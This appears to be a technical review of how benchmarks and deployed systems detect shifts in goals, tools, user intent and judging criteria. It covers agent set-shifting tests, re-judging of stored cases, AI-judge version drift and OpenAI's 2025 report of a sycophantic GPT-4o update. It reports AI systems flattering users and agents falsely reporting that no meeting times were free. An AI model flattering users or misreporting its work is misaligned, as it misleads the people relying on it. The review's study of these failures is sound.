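*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the NeuroCognition benchmark. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and the score for each rule was 5 divided by the number of attempts it took. Eleven people averaged 0.82 on the easier text version, or about six attempts per rule. The best models scored within or above the human range on text, including on a harder version with a fourth attribute.

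The models could reread all their earlier moves and results, while people in the standard condition had to remember them. When people could see the same history, their average on the easier text version rose to 0.86, so memory explains only a little of the difference between people and the models.

When shown pictures of cards, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They either drifted away from it or returned to one that feedback had ruled out. Drifting away from a correct rule is like acting on a false alarm in monitoring.

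Success at card sorting may not carry over to other work. Across the ten models, scores on the harder text version correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores on a test of switching between tasks during a conversation. With so few models, that figure is very uncertain.

### Agents whose tools stop working

Finding the rule is the whole task in card sorting, but an agent at work has to notice a change while doing something else. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents that scheduled meetings for a simulated user. Each agent had 15 tools for finding a free time, divided into three groups of five. All the tools did the same job under different names, but only one group worked at any moment, and the others returned a bare failure message. The working group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session.

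The goal stayed the same throughout this experiment. Only the reliability of the tools changed, which is a form of outcome drift.

After turn 40, Ye continued each session in three copies. In one copy, the tools that had worked at the start began working again, and in another, tools that had never worked began to work. Nothing changed in the third copy, which was the control. All three continued from the same saved conversation, so comparing the first two with the control isolates the effect of each change.

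The table shows results for the 25 turns after the split, averaged over 16 sessions per model. A task counted as complete if the agent called at least one working scheduling tool, made the necessary supporting calls, and took no forbidden action, such as sending an email the user had not asked for.

| Model | Tasks completed, no change | Tasks completed, first group works again | Tasks completed, new group works | Share of scheduling calls to working tools, no change | Share of scheduling calls to working tools, new group works |
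|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 52% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 86% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 70% | 23% |

Every model had the most trouble when the tools that now worked had never worked before. GPT-5.5 did best because it usually called tools from several groups in the same turn, so one of its calls was likely to succeed. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in a smaller test of six sessions. It completed 99% of tasks after a change to a new group, even though only 34% of its scheduling calls went to working tools.

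Some of the other failures were classic perseveration. In 12 of its 16 sessions, DeepSeek had settled on the second group before the third one took over. Whenever it failed to call a working tool after that change, it was still using the second group. MiMo had settled on the second group in only two sessions, so its failures mostly came from never finding a reliable routine.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they often noticed the failures but didn't change their approach. In one session, DeepSeek wrote "All failed", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead, and drafted the email. It kept doing this for all 25 turns. In another session, MiMo made eight calls to the two groups it already knew, mistook the broken tools for a full calendar, and drafted an email saying that no morning times were free.

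When clearer error messages marked the failed tools as temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were no better at concentrating on the group of tools that still worked. However, Ye ran only five sessions with these messages for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek.

The way agent software records failures may be part of the cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a call that has just failed. It points out that nearly all agent software copies the failed call word for word into the conversation, so the call is still in the model's context when it chooses what to do next.

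### What the rise from 0.14 to 0.86 measures

Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies the share of calls that went to working tools in each period after a scheduled change. An agent that always calls one working tool and one broken tool has a share of one half in each period. After three periods, its score is

½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125

even though it may have completed every task.

GPT-5.5's accuracy was low mainly because it habitually called extra tools. In the copies that ended after the first split, it scored 0.27 when the original tools began working again and 0.28 when nothing changed.

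Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that had just succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's average accuracy over all the schedules rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction also told agents not to mix groups in one turn, which raises the score whether or not they get better at noticing changes. A more useful sign of improvement is how often the agent called no working tool when only the new group worked. This fell from 18% of turns to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek.

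The weaker models gained little. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo and from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini. MiMo missed the new working group more often with the instruction than without it.

The way Ye described the tools also affected the results. In a test with five cloud-storage services, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when Ye described them as parts of a whole, but only about one per turn when he described them as competitors. Its accuracy was zero with the first description and 0.28 with the second. Gemini also called fewer services when they were described as competitors, but it usually picked one that didn't work.

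Switching after one failure works here because a failed tool keeps failing until the next change. At a refund shop with a normal success rate of 90%, an agent that switched its approach after every failure would switch in about 1 in 10 cases even when nothing had changed. Ye suggests making the tools fail at random in future tests, so that one failure is no longer enough to detect a change.

### Changes that users state in conversation

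When users say they want something else, the agent doesn't have to infer the change from failures. Even so, many earlier tests with simulated users kept the users' preferences fixed for the whole task, according to *AcCoRD* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for changing preferences.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as logging in, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge, and often signals openly when it switches to the next one. The agent counts as having recovered from a switch if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of switches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%.

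An agent that acknowledges a goal may still fail to achieve it. On those airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered more often than Claude, but Claude had the best overall task score, 69.9% compared with GPT-4o's 59.5%. The recovery rate also counts every handover to a human as a failure, even if a human was better placed to help.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took problems with known answers, made each one the last request in a conversation, and wrote earlier turns that led up to it. The user might reveal a detail late, revise one by changing New York to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking it. This method makes the final answer easier to check because the original answer key still applies.

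The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice. The last row combines all three kinds, which makes six changes.

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
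| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Switching tasks reduced accuracy the most in maths and database queries, while revising details reduced it little. In web research, the largest drop came from revealing details gradually, even though the user's wishes never changed. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from having to assemble a request from several messages. The software column covers only 50 problems, so its small differences mean little.

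Some other models failed completely at software repair. GPT-5.1's score fell from 72% to zero, mainly because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, most of them on searching through files. The drop therefore reflects how it used its calls more than whether it understood the new request.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed the IntentFlux benchmark to test how models handle outdated instructions. Its simulated users replace some details and withdraw some requirements. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change how the final answer was judged. They gave eight models 125 tasks, both as a single message and as conversations with different amounts of outdated information.

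In the hardest conversations, the share of fully correct answers fell by 34 to 45 percentage points. It dropped from 59% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 61% to 22% for GPT-5.4 and from 63% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether length alone lowered the scores by stating the whole task at the start of an equally long conversation, in which the user then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score, which gives partial credit on some tasks, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the long conversation without changes and 0.469 for the one with changes. Extra turns therefore explain about a seventh of the drop from 0.778 to 0.469. Some of the rest could come from the difficulty of piecing together a task from separate messages, which the control didn't test because it gave the whole task at once.

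The effect also varied by task. In the initial trials with Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores on code and maths fell sharply as outdated information increased, but scores on writing function calls rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.71.

### Knowing the new request but not following it

An agent can give an outdated answer because it missed the change, or because it noticed the change but the earlier conversation still affected its work. An agent that missed the change needs a better way to track what the user wants. One that noticed it may also need to work from a clean statement of the request.

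One way to tell them apart is to ask the model what the user's current request is. Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 do this after each turn of the maths conversations, and another model checked its answers. GPT-5.1 identified the request correctly 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% of the time after two switches of task.

When researchers restated the full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with switched tasks rose from 65% to 75%. Its accuracy was 80% when the whole problem came in one message. Restating the request therefore recovered two thirds of the loss, so most of the loss came from trouble tracking the request. The remaining gap is five problems out of 100 and could be partly chance.

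Zhang and colleagues found a larger remaining problem in a similar test with Qwen3.5-122B. The model averaged 0.778 when it answered from a single message, but 0.367 in conversations with changes. Supplying the exact final request just before it answered raised the conversation average to 0.549, which left more than half of the loss.

That remainder doesn't prove that the model was obeying withdrawn instructions, because the old conversation may interfere with the work in other ways. When users deleted a requirement, agents often correctly left it out of the final answer. In function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place.

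Summarising the conversation is not enough, because a summary can keep both the old and new versions of a detail. Two existing systems that compress conversations scored 0.354 and 0.392, close to the score of 0.367 without any help. A tracker that listed the requirements still in force and removed conclusions based on withdrawn ones raised the score to 0.467. But in a separate comparison, simpler reminders using the same amount of computation did about as well, so the list itself may not have caused the improvement.

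The same difficulty arises when an assistant remembers a user over many sessions. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes one user whose tastes in food change. An agent that kept rewriting its memory crossed out the user's old liking for spicy food and pork, while one that retrieved past records kept getting outdated preferences. This single illustrative case shows how an agent can act on an old goal after the user has clearly stated a new one.

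In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent using live tools no longer lost partial credit when the simulated user repeated the complete final request at the end. A company could get some of the same benefit by having its agent confirm the full request before acting, but this helps only if someone knows what has changed and says so.

### When only feedback reveals a new goal

The refund shop's problem is harder, because nobody tells the assistant about the new rule. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) comes closest to this situation. In its simulation, an agent picks a skill for each user's request and learns only whether the user liked the choice. Halfway through, at round 250, every user's preferences are replaced with new, randomly drawn ones, and the agent is not told.

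A language model working without learned statistics picked the preferred skill in 23.7% of final tests when preferences stayed fixed and 24.5% when they changed. It had probably learned too little about the old preferences for the change to lower its accuracy. The experiment measures the loss from wrong choices and the final accuracy, but not the detection delay or false-alarm rate.

*CAPTURE* (2026) also doesn't tell the agent when preferences change. Its 480 simulated users change their preferences abruptly, gradually or back and forth, and some have different preferences in different contexts. The paper tests whether an agent can tell a real change of mind from false information planted in its memory. But the agent can learn about changes from what users say, so it doesn't have to infer a new goal from successes and failures alone.

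Card sorting does require that inference, but it provides perfect feedback after every choice. The refund assistant would receive few verdicts, some two weeks late, and about one in ten would be failures even if the rule had not changed. The card-sorting results don't show how well a model performs under those conditions. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the strongest available, and current ones may do better.

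The experiments also don't show whether an agent can identify the cause of a change. Ye's method of splitting sessions could test this by starting several copies of a refund agent from the same conversation. For one copy, reviewers would switch to the new rule without saying so. For another, the bank would start rejecting refunds, and for the control nothing would change. Researchers could then count how many verdicts pass before the agent changes its replies or asks what the shop wants, and how often the control does either.

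## Judging old cases again to measure a changed criterion

When the shop judges stored cases again, the request, reply and outcome stay the same, so any difference in the verdicts comes from a change in the judging. To use this method, the shop has to start saving cases and verdicts while the old criterion still applies.

### How to run the comparison

The shop saves the request, reply, outcome and verdict for a random sample of cases. Later, reviewers judge those cases again without seeing the first verdicts. Ideally, the shop mixes the old cases with current ones so that the reviewers don't know which are which.

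Both verdicts have to be based on the same record. Suppose a reviewer passed a case on the day the ticket closed, and the customer wrote again a week later. If the second reviewer sees that message, the verdict may change because of the new information, even if both reviewers follow the same rule. The shop can prevent this by waiting 14 days before the first verdict and then freezing the record.

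Reviewers don't always agree with their own earlier verdicts, so some reversals will happen anyway. To measure the normal rate, the shop can have them judge some cases twice within a few days. Suppose they reverse 5% of their verdicts. Among 400 old cases, the shop should then expect 20 reversals, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4

If reviewers reverse 60 verdicts, the count is about nine standard deviations above expectation. But the 5% is itself an estimate. If it came from 400 cases judged twice, allowing for its uncertainty reduces the gap to 4.7 standard deviations, which is still strong evidence that the judging has changed.

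Smaller changes take more cases to detect. If a new rule affected only 2% of verdicts, the shop would expect 28 reversals instead of 20, an increase of less than two standard deviations. It would need about 1,100 old cases for the expected increase to reach three standard deviations.

### What the direction of the reversals shows

If 85% of cases succeed, the 400 old cases contain about 340 successes and 60 failures. When nothing has changed, reversals should be equally common in both directions, about 10 each way. Suppose that 50 of the 60 reversals turn a success into a failure and 10 do the opposite. McNemar's test compares these two numbers and ignores every case whose verdict stayed the same:

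z = (50 − 10) / √(50 + 10) = 5.2

The reviewers have become stricter. Ordinary inconsistency could explain all 10 cases that changed from failure to success, so the new rule has probably added a reason to fail a case but no reason to pass one.

If 30 of the 60 reversals go each way, McNemar's test statistic is zero and the success rate stays at 85%. But 60 reversals are still far too many, so the reviewers must be using a different criterion. The shop needs the total number of reversals to see whether verdicts have changed, and McNemar's test to see whether they have shifted towards success or failure.

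The reversed cases can also show what the new rule is. If 45 of the 50 newly failed cases involve a customer who wrote again, and few of the remaining successes do, reviewers have probably started to count repeat contact against a case. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool based on a similar comparison. Attune looks for what cases with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest, and the rules it derives must account for every case.

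### Trend scoring in educational tests

If a test's raters are stricter this year than last year, students will seem to have got worse. To check for this, testing organisations have raters rescore a selection of answers from an earlier test and compare the new scores with the original ones. This is called trend scoring.

*Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) is a study of an American licensing test for new educators. Multiple-choice questions made up 70% of the score and written answers the rest. When the testing programme reused two versions of the test, raters also rescored the written answers of 532 earlier candidates on one version and 547 on the other. They scored these answers mixed in with the new ones, with two raters for each answer.

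The earlier candidates' average total fell by 0.84 points out of 114 on one version and rose by 0.72 out of 113 on the other. These shifts are less than a tenth of the spread between candidates, but the programme treats a shift of more than half a point as large because it tends to change the reported score. At the most common pass mark, ignoring the shift would have given 2% to 3% of candidates the opposite result. Liao and colleagues warn that a series of small shifts in the same direction could substantially change the standard for passing.

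They also tried to avoid rescoring by comparing the two groups of candidates only on their multiple-choice answers, which need no human judgement. The typical error was still more than half a point. The refund shop would face a similar problem if it tried to infer a change in its reviewers' standards from ticket closures.

Other programmes report fairly stable scoring. In the 2019 round of TIMSS, an international study of maths and science achievement, old and new scores for fourth-grade maths answers were identical 97% of the time on average. In a typical country, agreement on the least consistent question was 87%. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimates that accumulated drift changed students' scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Essay raters had become slightly stricter on some traits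 and moderately more lenient on others. Measurement Inc. is a commercial test-scoring company, but it published the study in an academic journal.

*Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes the work that maintains this stability, including scoring guides with examples of borderline answers and international training sessions for raters. When a question returns in a later round, its guide must stay the same, so any systematic shift in scoring is a fault to correct. The refund shop has no fixed standard, so the same pattern of reversals could be a fault in its reviewing or the new criterion it is looking for.

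### Choosing which old cases to judge

Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures can produce a false alarm. The shop might prefer to take 200 of each because a random sample of 400 cases contains only about 60 failures. But ordinary inconsistency reverses about 10 of every 340 successes and 10 of every 60 failures, because a larger share of the failures were doubtful to begin with. In the balanced sample, the shop should therefore expect about 6 successes to be rejudged as failures and 33 failures as successes. McNemar's test would then indicate, by more than four standard deviations, that reviewers had become more lenient, even though nothing had changed.

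Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found the same problem in simulations of test scoring. Standard paired tests raised far too many false alarms on balanced samples but worked properly when the sample matched the original mix of scores. For other samples, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend scoring some answers twice at the start, then comparing later reversals with those early ones, separately for each original score. With this correction, the false-alarm rate averaged about 2% whichever way they chose the sample.

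### People revise their criteria as they judge

Shreya Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* and compare it to teachers updating a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes are common.

Criteria drift can make the baseline unreliable for a later comparison. Suppose the shop's reviewers judged 400 cases in January and settled on a rule only halfway through. If they judge the same cases again in March and reverse 60 verdicts, 45 of them among the first 200 cases, much of the change probably happened during the January session. The shop should record the order of the verdicts and have the early cases judged again before using them as a baseline.

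*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people adapt their criteria to the outputs they read, but it raises the question of how much of this is a genuine change and how much a reaction to those particular outputs. The shop could test this with two groups of reviewers. One would read a batch of January's cases and the other a batch of March's, and then both would judge the same old cases. If their verdicts differed, the standard would depend partly on what reviewers had just read.

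### When an update changes an AI judge

If the judge is a language model, updating it can reverse more verdicts than a change of policy would. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 both reviewed 22 papers in one sample. Fifteen moved from the accept side to the reject side, and none moved the other way. Running either version again changed the verdict on only one paper. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later Opus version.

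The newer model did more than apply a higher pass mark. Guo removed the scores from both versions' written reviews and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the text. The acceptance rate was 35 points lower with the reviews by Opus 5.5, and 24 points of that gap remained after a neutral rewrite. The rewritten reviews by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. When GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the papers, the papers supported most of those from both versions. An updated judge may therefore reverse old verdicts partly because it finds more weaknesses, even if the criterion is the same.

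A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), models scored 977 essays written for Brazil's school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Across five version changes, the average score rose twice and fell three times, by between 19 and 133 points. An update also may not make the judge more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases, and found that only one step to a larger model or newer release reliably improved accuracy.

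A small, fixed set of old cases can reveal such shifts. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. Checking only how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores would be much less informative, because the 12 judges in the study had similar correlations but differed in average severity by up to 219 points.

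Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose a test of about 200 calls on fixed cases before a new judge goes into use. They ask three questions in order:

- Does the judge still distinguish good cases from bad ones? If more than half of the cases get the same score, the company should not use it.
- Does it rank cases differently, beyond the changes that come from running the same version twice? If so, the company should rescore its old cases with the new judge or keep the old one.
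- Do more than 10% of cases cross the pass mark while the ranking stays much the same? Then adjusting the scores may be enough.

After one update, the judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each. Its average score had also risen, so a company that looked only at the average would have concluded that the judge had become more lenient.

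The check can also run continuously, as in Li's anchor method. Li used 200 anchors with human labels and had the judge rescore one for every five live cases. The median delay before the method detected the silent version update was 498 live cases, or about 100 rescored anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 live cases, it detected the update in only 4 of 60 runs. Checking too rarely can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge much harsher, the monitor of product quality, which relied on the same judge, often raised an alarm long before the sparse anchor check did. As a result, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

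The anchors' human labels can go out of date when what people want changes, so Li suggests refreshing them periodically. People need to do the relabeling, because *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that an AI judge may keep its old verdicts even when given the new rule.

### Separating new judges from a new criterion

Suppose the shop replaced half its reviewers between January and March. The 60 reversals could then reflect the new reviewers' habits. To check, the shop can have one January reviewer and one new reviewer judge each old case. If the January reviewers reverse 5% of the verdicts and the new ones reverse 15%, the change of staff is the likely cause. If both groups reverse 15%, the change of staff isn't the likely cause, but the January reviewers may have become stricter without anyone intending it. The shop's managers still have to say whether they want the March verdicts.

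With an AI judge, the shop can run the old and new models with both the old and new instructions, which gives four sets of verdicts on the same cases. Comparing the verdicts separates the effect of the model from that of the instructions. This requires access to the old model, which a provider can withdraw unless the shop has downloaded the model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after the provider classed it as a legacy model.

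### Judges who remember the case

A reviewer who remembers a case may repeat the old verdict to stay consistent. If reviewers remembered 40% of the 400 cases and repeated those verdicts, the 60 reversals would shrink to about 36. The shop can reduce this effect by waiting longer or by giving each case to someone who hasn't seen it, although two reviewers can disagree even when the criterion hasn't changed.

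An AI judge may have seen old cases in training. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it reported recognising, when Guo would have expected it to accept about 5. But it also reported recognising papers first posted months after its release, so these reports are not reliable evidence of memory. Guo's main comparisons avoid the problem by using papers that had not yet received a decision. The shop's private records are less likely to be in a model's training data, but the judge should not have access to a log of past verdicts.

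### When old cases no longer represent current ones

Judging a fixed set of old cases again can underestimate or overestimate a change. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 fixed cases but by 0.73 on a larger pool. The new version of Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the fixed cases but only 0.11 on the pool, where the difference could have been due to chance.

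Adding recent cases helps, but the shop should also keep some of the original verdicts. Suppose a gradual change affects another 2% of verdicts each month. Comparing each month with the one before would give about 28 reversals in 400 cases, few enough to mistake for chance. Comparing the fifth month with the original verdicts would give about 60.

A rule that affects only a few old cases is also easy to miss. Business customers make 5% of requests, so a random sample of 400 contains about 20 of them. If a new rule reversed half of those verdicts, the total number of reversals would rise from 20 to about 30, an increase of only 2.2 standard deviations. Sampling 200 old business cases instead would produce about 100 reversals and make the change clear.

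If the rule concerns a product the shop has just started selling, there are no old cases to judge. Reviewers could instead judge each new case twice, once by the written January rule and once by what they now think the shop wants. Differences between the two judgments would show where the old rule no longer fits. But this works only if reviewers can apply a rule they no longer believe in, and the January rule may not cover the new product at all.

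### What re-judging costs

At 100 judgements a day, re-judging 400 cases takes four days of the reviewers' time. If the shop sets aside 10 judgements a day for old cases, the full batch takes 40 days. By the first-order formula, a sequential test with one false alarm per 10,000 re-judged cases could detect the rise from 5% to 15% after about 130 old cases, or 13 days.

Test programmes also look for ways to make rescoring cheaper. Liao and colleagues found that using one rater instead of two to rescore the old answers changed the corrected scores by only 0.13 to 0.30 points on average. With Li's AI judges, the monitoring system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every live case. Rescoring the anchors accounted for nearly a third of the system's cost.

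Judging old cases again also saves the refund shop time. If the shop recorded whether January's customers came back, reviewers can apply the new rule to those cases on the day it takes effect, without the 14-day wait.

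## What has happened in deployed systems, and how they are monitored

Companies rarely publish what their monitors showed when a deployed system went wrong. OpenAI did so in 2025, after releasing a ChatGPT update with a fault that its tests had missed. The criterion for success had not changed in that case, but the measures no longer tracked it.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

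A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before the release. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts.

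The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write replies, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

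Users soon complained that the model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the problem and about five to remove the update. It doesn't report which signals changed first, or whether the thumbs-up rate fell.

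OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, so the assistant's replies had changed but the criterion had not. The measure of success was also faulty, because users sometimes give better ratings to replies that agree with them. An A/B test compares two versions by the same measure, so it can't show that the measure favours the wrong one. A control chart of thumbs-up ratings would have had the same weakness and might have shown an improvement.

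The incident also involved input drift. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A flattering reply can do more harm to someone making a serious decision, such as whether to leave a marriage, than to someone making a minor one.

After the April update, OpenAI changed its rule for approving releases. It committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's personality, even if A/B tests look good. The April update passed under the old rule, but the same test results and doubts from testers could lead to it being blocked under the new one. OpenAI announced this change, so detecting it did not require a statistical monitor.

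OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may be a better measure, but it takes longer to collect, just as the refund shop has to wait 14 days to learn whether a customer stays away.

### New definitions and new laws

Authorities often announce a new criterion, but a deployed system can keep applying the old one. In 2016, an international group of specialists redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The older definition required an infection and at least two of four signs, which included fever and a fast heartbeat. The new definition requires evidence that the infection is impairing the patient's organs. A patient with pneumonia, a fever and a fast heartbeat but healthy organs therefore no longer counts as having sepsis.

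Suppose a hospital uses a model that learned the old definition of sepsis. Of every 100 patients it flags, 60 have sepsis by the old definition and 35 by the new one. If doctors start labelling cases by the new definition, the measured share of correct alerts will drop from 60% to 35%, and a monitor should quickly detect the drop. But if the hospital's software continues to label cases by the old definition, the measured share will stay at 60%. Monitoring the patients' temperatures and heart rates won't reveal the change in either case.

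A more recent example is the European Union's amendment of its AI Act in July 2026. The Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In June, an AI legal assistant would have been right to say that these requirements would apply to such software from 2 August 2026. After the amendment, the correct date was 2 December 2027. This fits the definition of a criterion change because the same answer to the same question would now be judged wrong, although one could also say that the criterion was always to state the current law and that the law changed.

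The amendment also clarified which AI systems count as safety components of a product, which affects whether they are high-risk. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that a system intended solely for convenience or user assistance, for example, does not have a safety function. A tool that sorts products into high-risk and other categories might therefore have to relabel some of them, even if their makers had changed nothing.

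A company could learn of the legal change and its date by reading the official announcement. If it relied on complaints, it would have to wait until a customer acted on an outdated answer or checked it against the new law.

### What the public record leaves out

Many changes of objective have no official date, so nobody can calculate the detection delay. Klarna admitted in 2025 that it had put too much weight on cost, but we can't tell from that admission when customers or managers first wanted something else.

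*Reliability of AI Agents* describes a production agent whose quality jumped on a known date. The cause is unknown, so nobody can classify the case.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because a company can't report a change that it never noticed. Suppose the criteria change at ten companies. Four notice after an average of five days, and six never do. The published cases would show an average delay of five days and no missed changes.

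Companies may also choose not to report the changes they find. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of people who develop, use and study AI systems. Some said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that news coverage heavily influences which incidents people track. Incident databases also use different criteria for inclusion, so their counts are hard to compare.

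Even in the ChatGPT case, it is unclear when the sycophancy began. OpenAI knows when it released the April update, but it had made other major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024 and had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. If an earlier update made the model slightly more sycophantic, users may have been receiving worse replies for months.

A company can learn more about the changes its monitoring misses by deliberately introducing some. The refund shop could have a few reviewers secretly apply a different rule to some of their cases for two weeks, then see whether the monitoring team noticed. Each trial would have a known change point, as in the benchmarks, but would use the shop's own data and staff. The shop would have to exclude the altered verdicts from its training data and reports.

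### What practitioners report

In 2025, Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers. Many of the participants' complaints concerned basic steps needed before using a control chart. Some asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. Participants also said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding an anomaly.

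Participants also said they lacked reliable reference answers for judging outputs, and some worried about the cost of keeping people involved as systems grow. Participants doubted the value of automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, because most users ignore them and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

This evidence shows which problems practitioners encounter, but not how common they are. More than half of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and about 42 worked for organisations that deploy or distribute AI systems. People could choose more than one role. The organisers didn't record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

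A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for monitoring after deployment. Some hospitals may monitor tools that came without a plan, and a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and warn that patients may suffer significant harm before doctors notice a decline in a tool's performance.

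How often to monitor was an open question at the NIST workshops, where one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The frequency matters even if the total number of judgements stays the same. Suppose the refund shop collected 9,000 judgements every quarter and reviewed them all on the last day. An average of 45 days would pass between a change and the next review, and the assistant would answer about 450,000 requests in that time. If the shop instead collected and reviewed 100 of them each day, it could detect a ten-point fall in the success rate within about two days.

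Dolin and colleagues propose replacing occasional checks with formal statistical tests. Engineers would first test whether the data had changed, then whether the model's performance had dropped by more than a chosen tolerance τ. If M₀ is the original performance and M₁ the current performance, the second test looks for evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

The engineers choose how to calculate M, and the test uses the same calculation for both periods. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, M₀ could come from verdicts under the old definition and M₁ from verdicts under the new one. The test might correctly raise an alarm, but the hospital could mistake the effect of the new definition for a decline in the model's performance. To compare the two periods fairly, it would need to judge the old cases again under the new definition.

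### The population stability index

Companies can monitor inputs without waiting for anyone to judge a case, for example with the population stability index (PSI). Analysts sort past and current cases into the same groups, such as income bands or ranges of a model's score, and calculate

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

The sum runs over the groups, and the index is zero if every group's share is unchanged. The index equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from old to new plus the divergence from new to old. The same measure of difference determines how long a control chart takes to detect a change.

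By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. In the refund shop's first example, lost parcels raised disputed deliveries from 20% to 50% of requests. This gives

0.3 × log(0.5/0.2) − 0.3 × log(0.5/0.8) = 0.42

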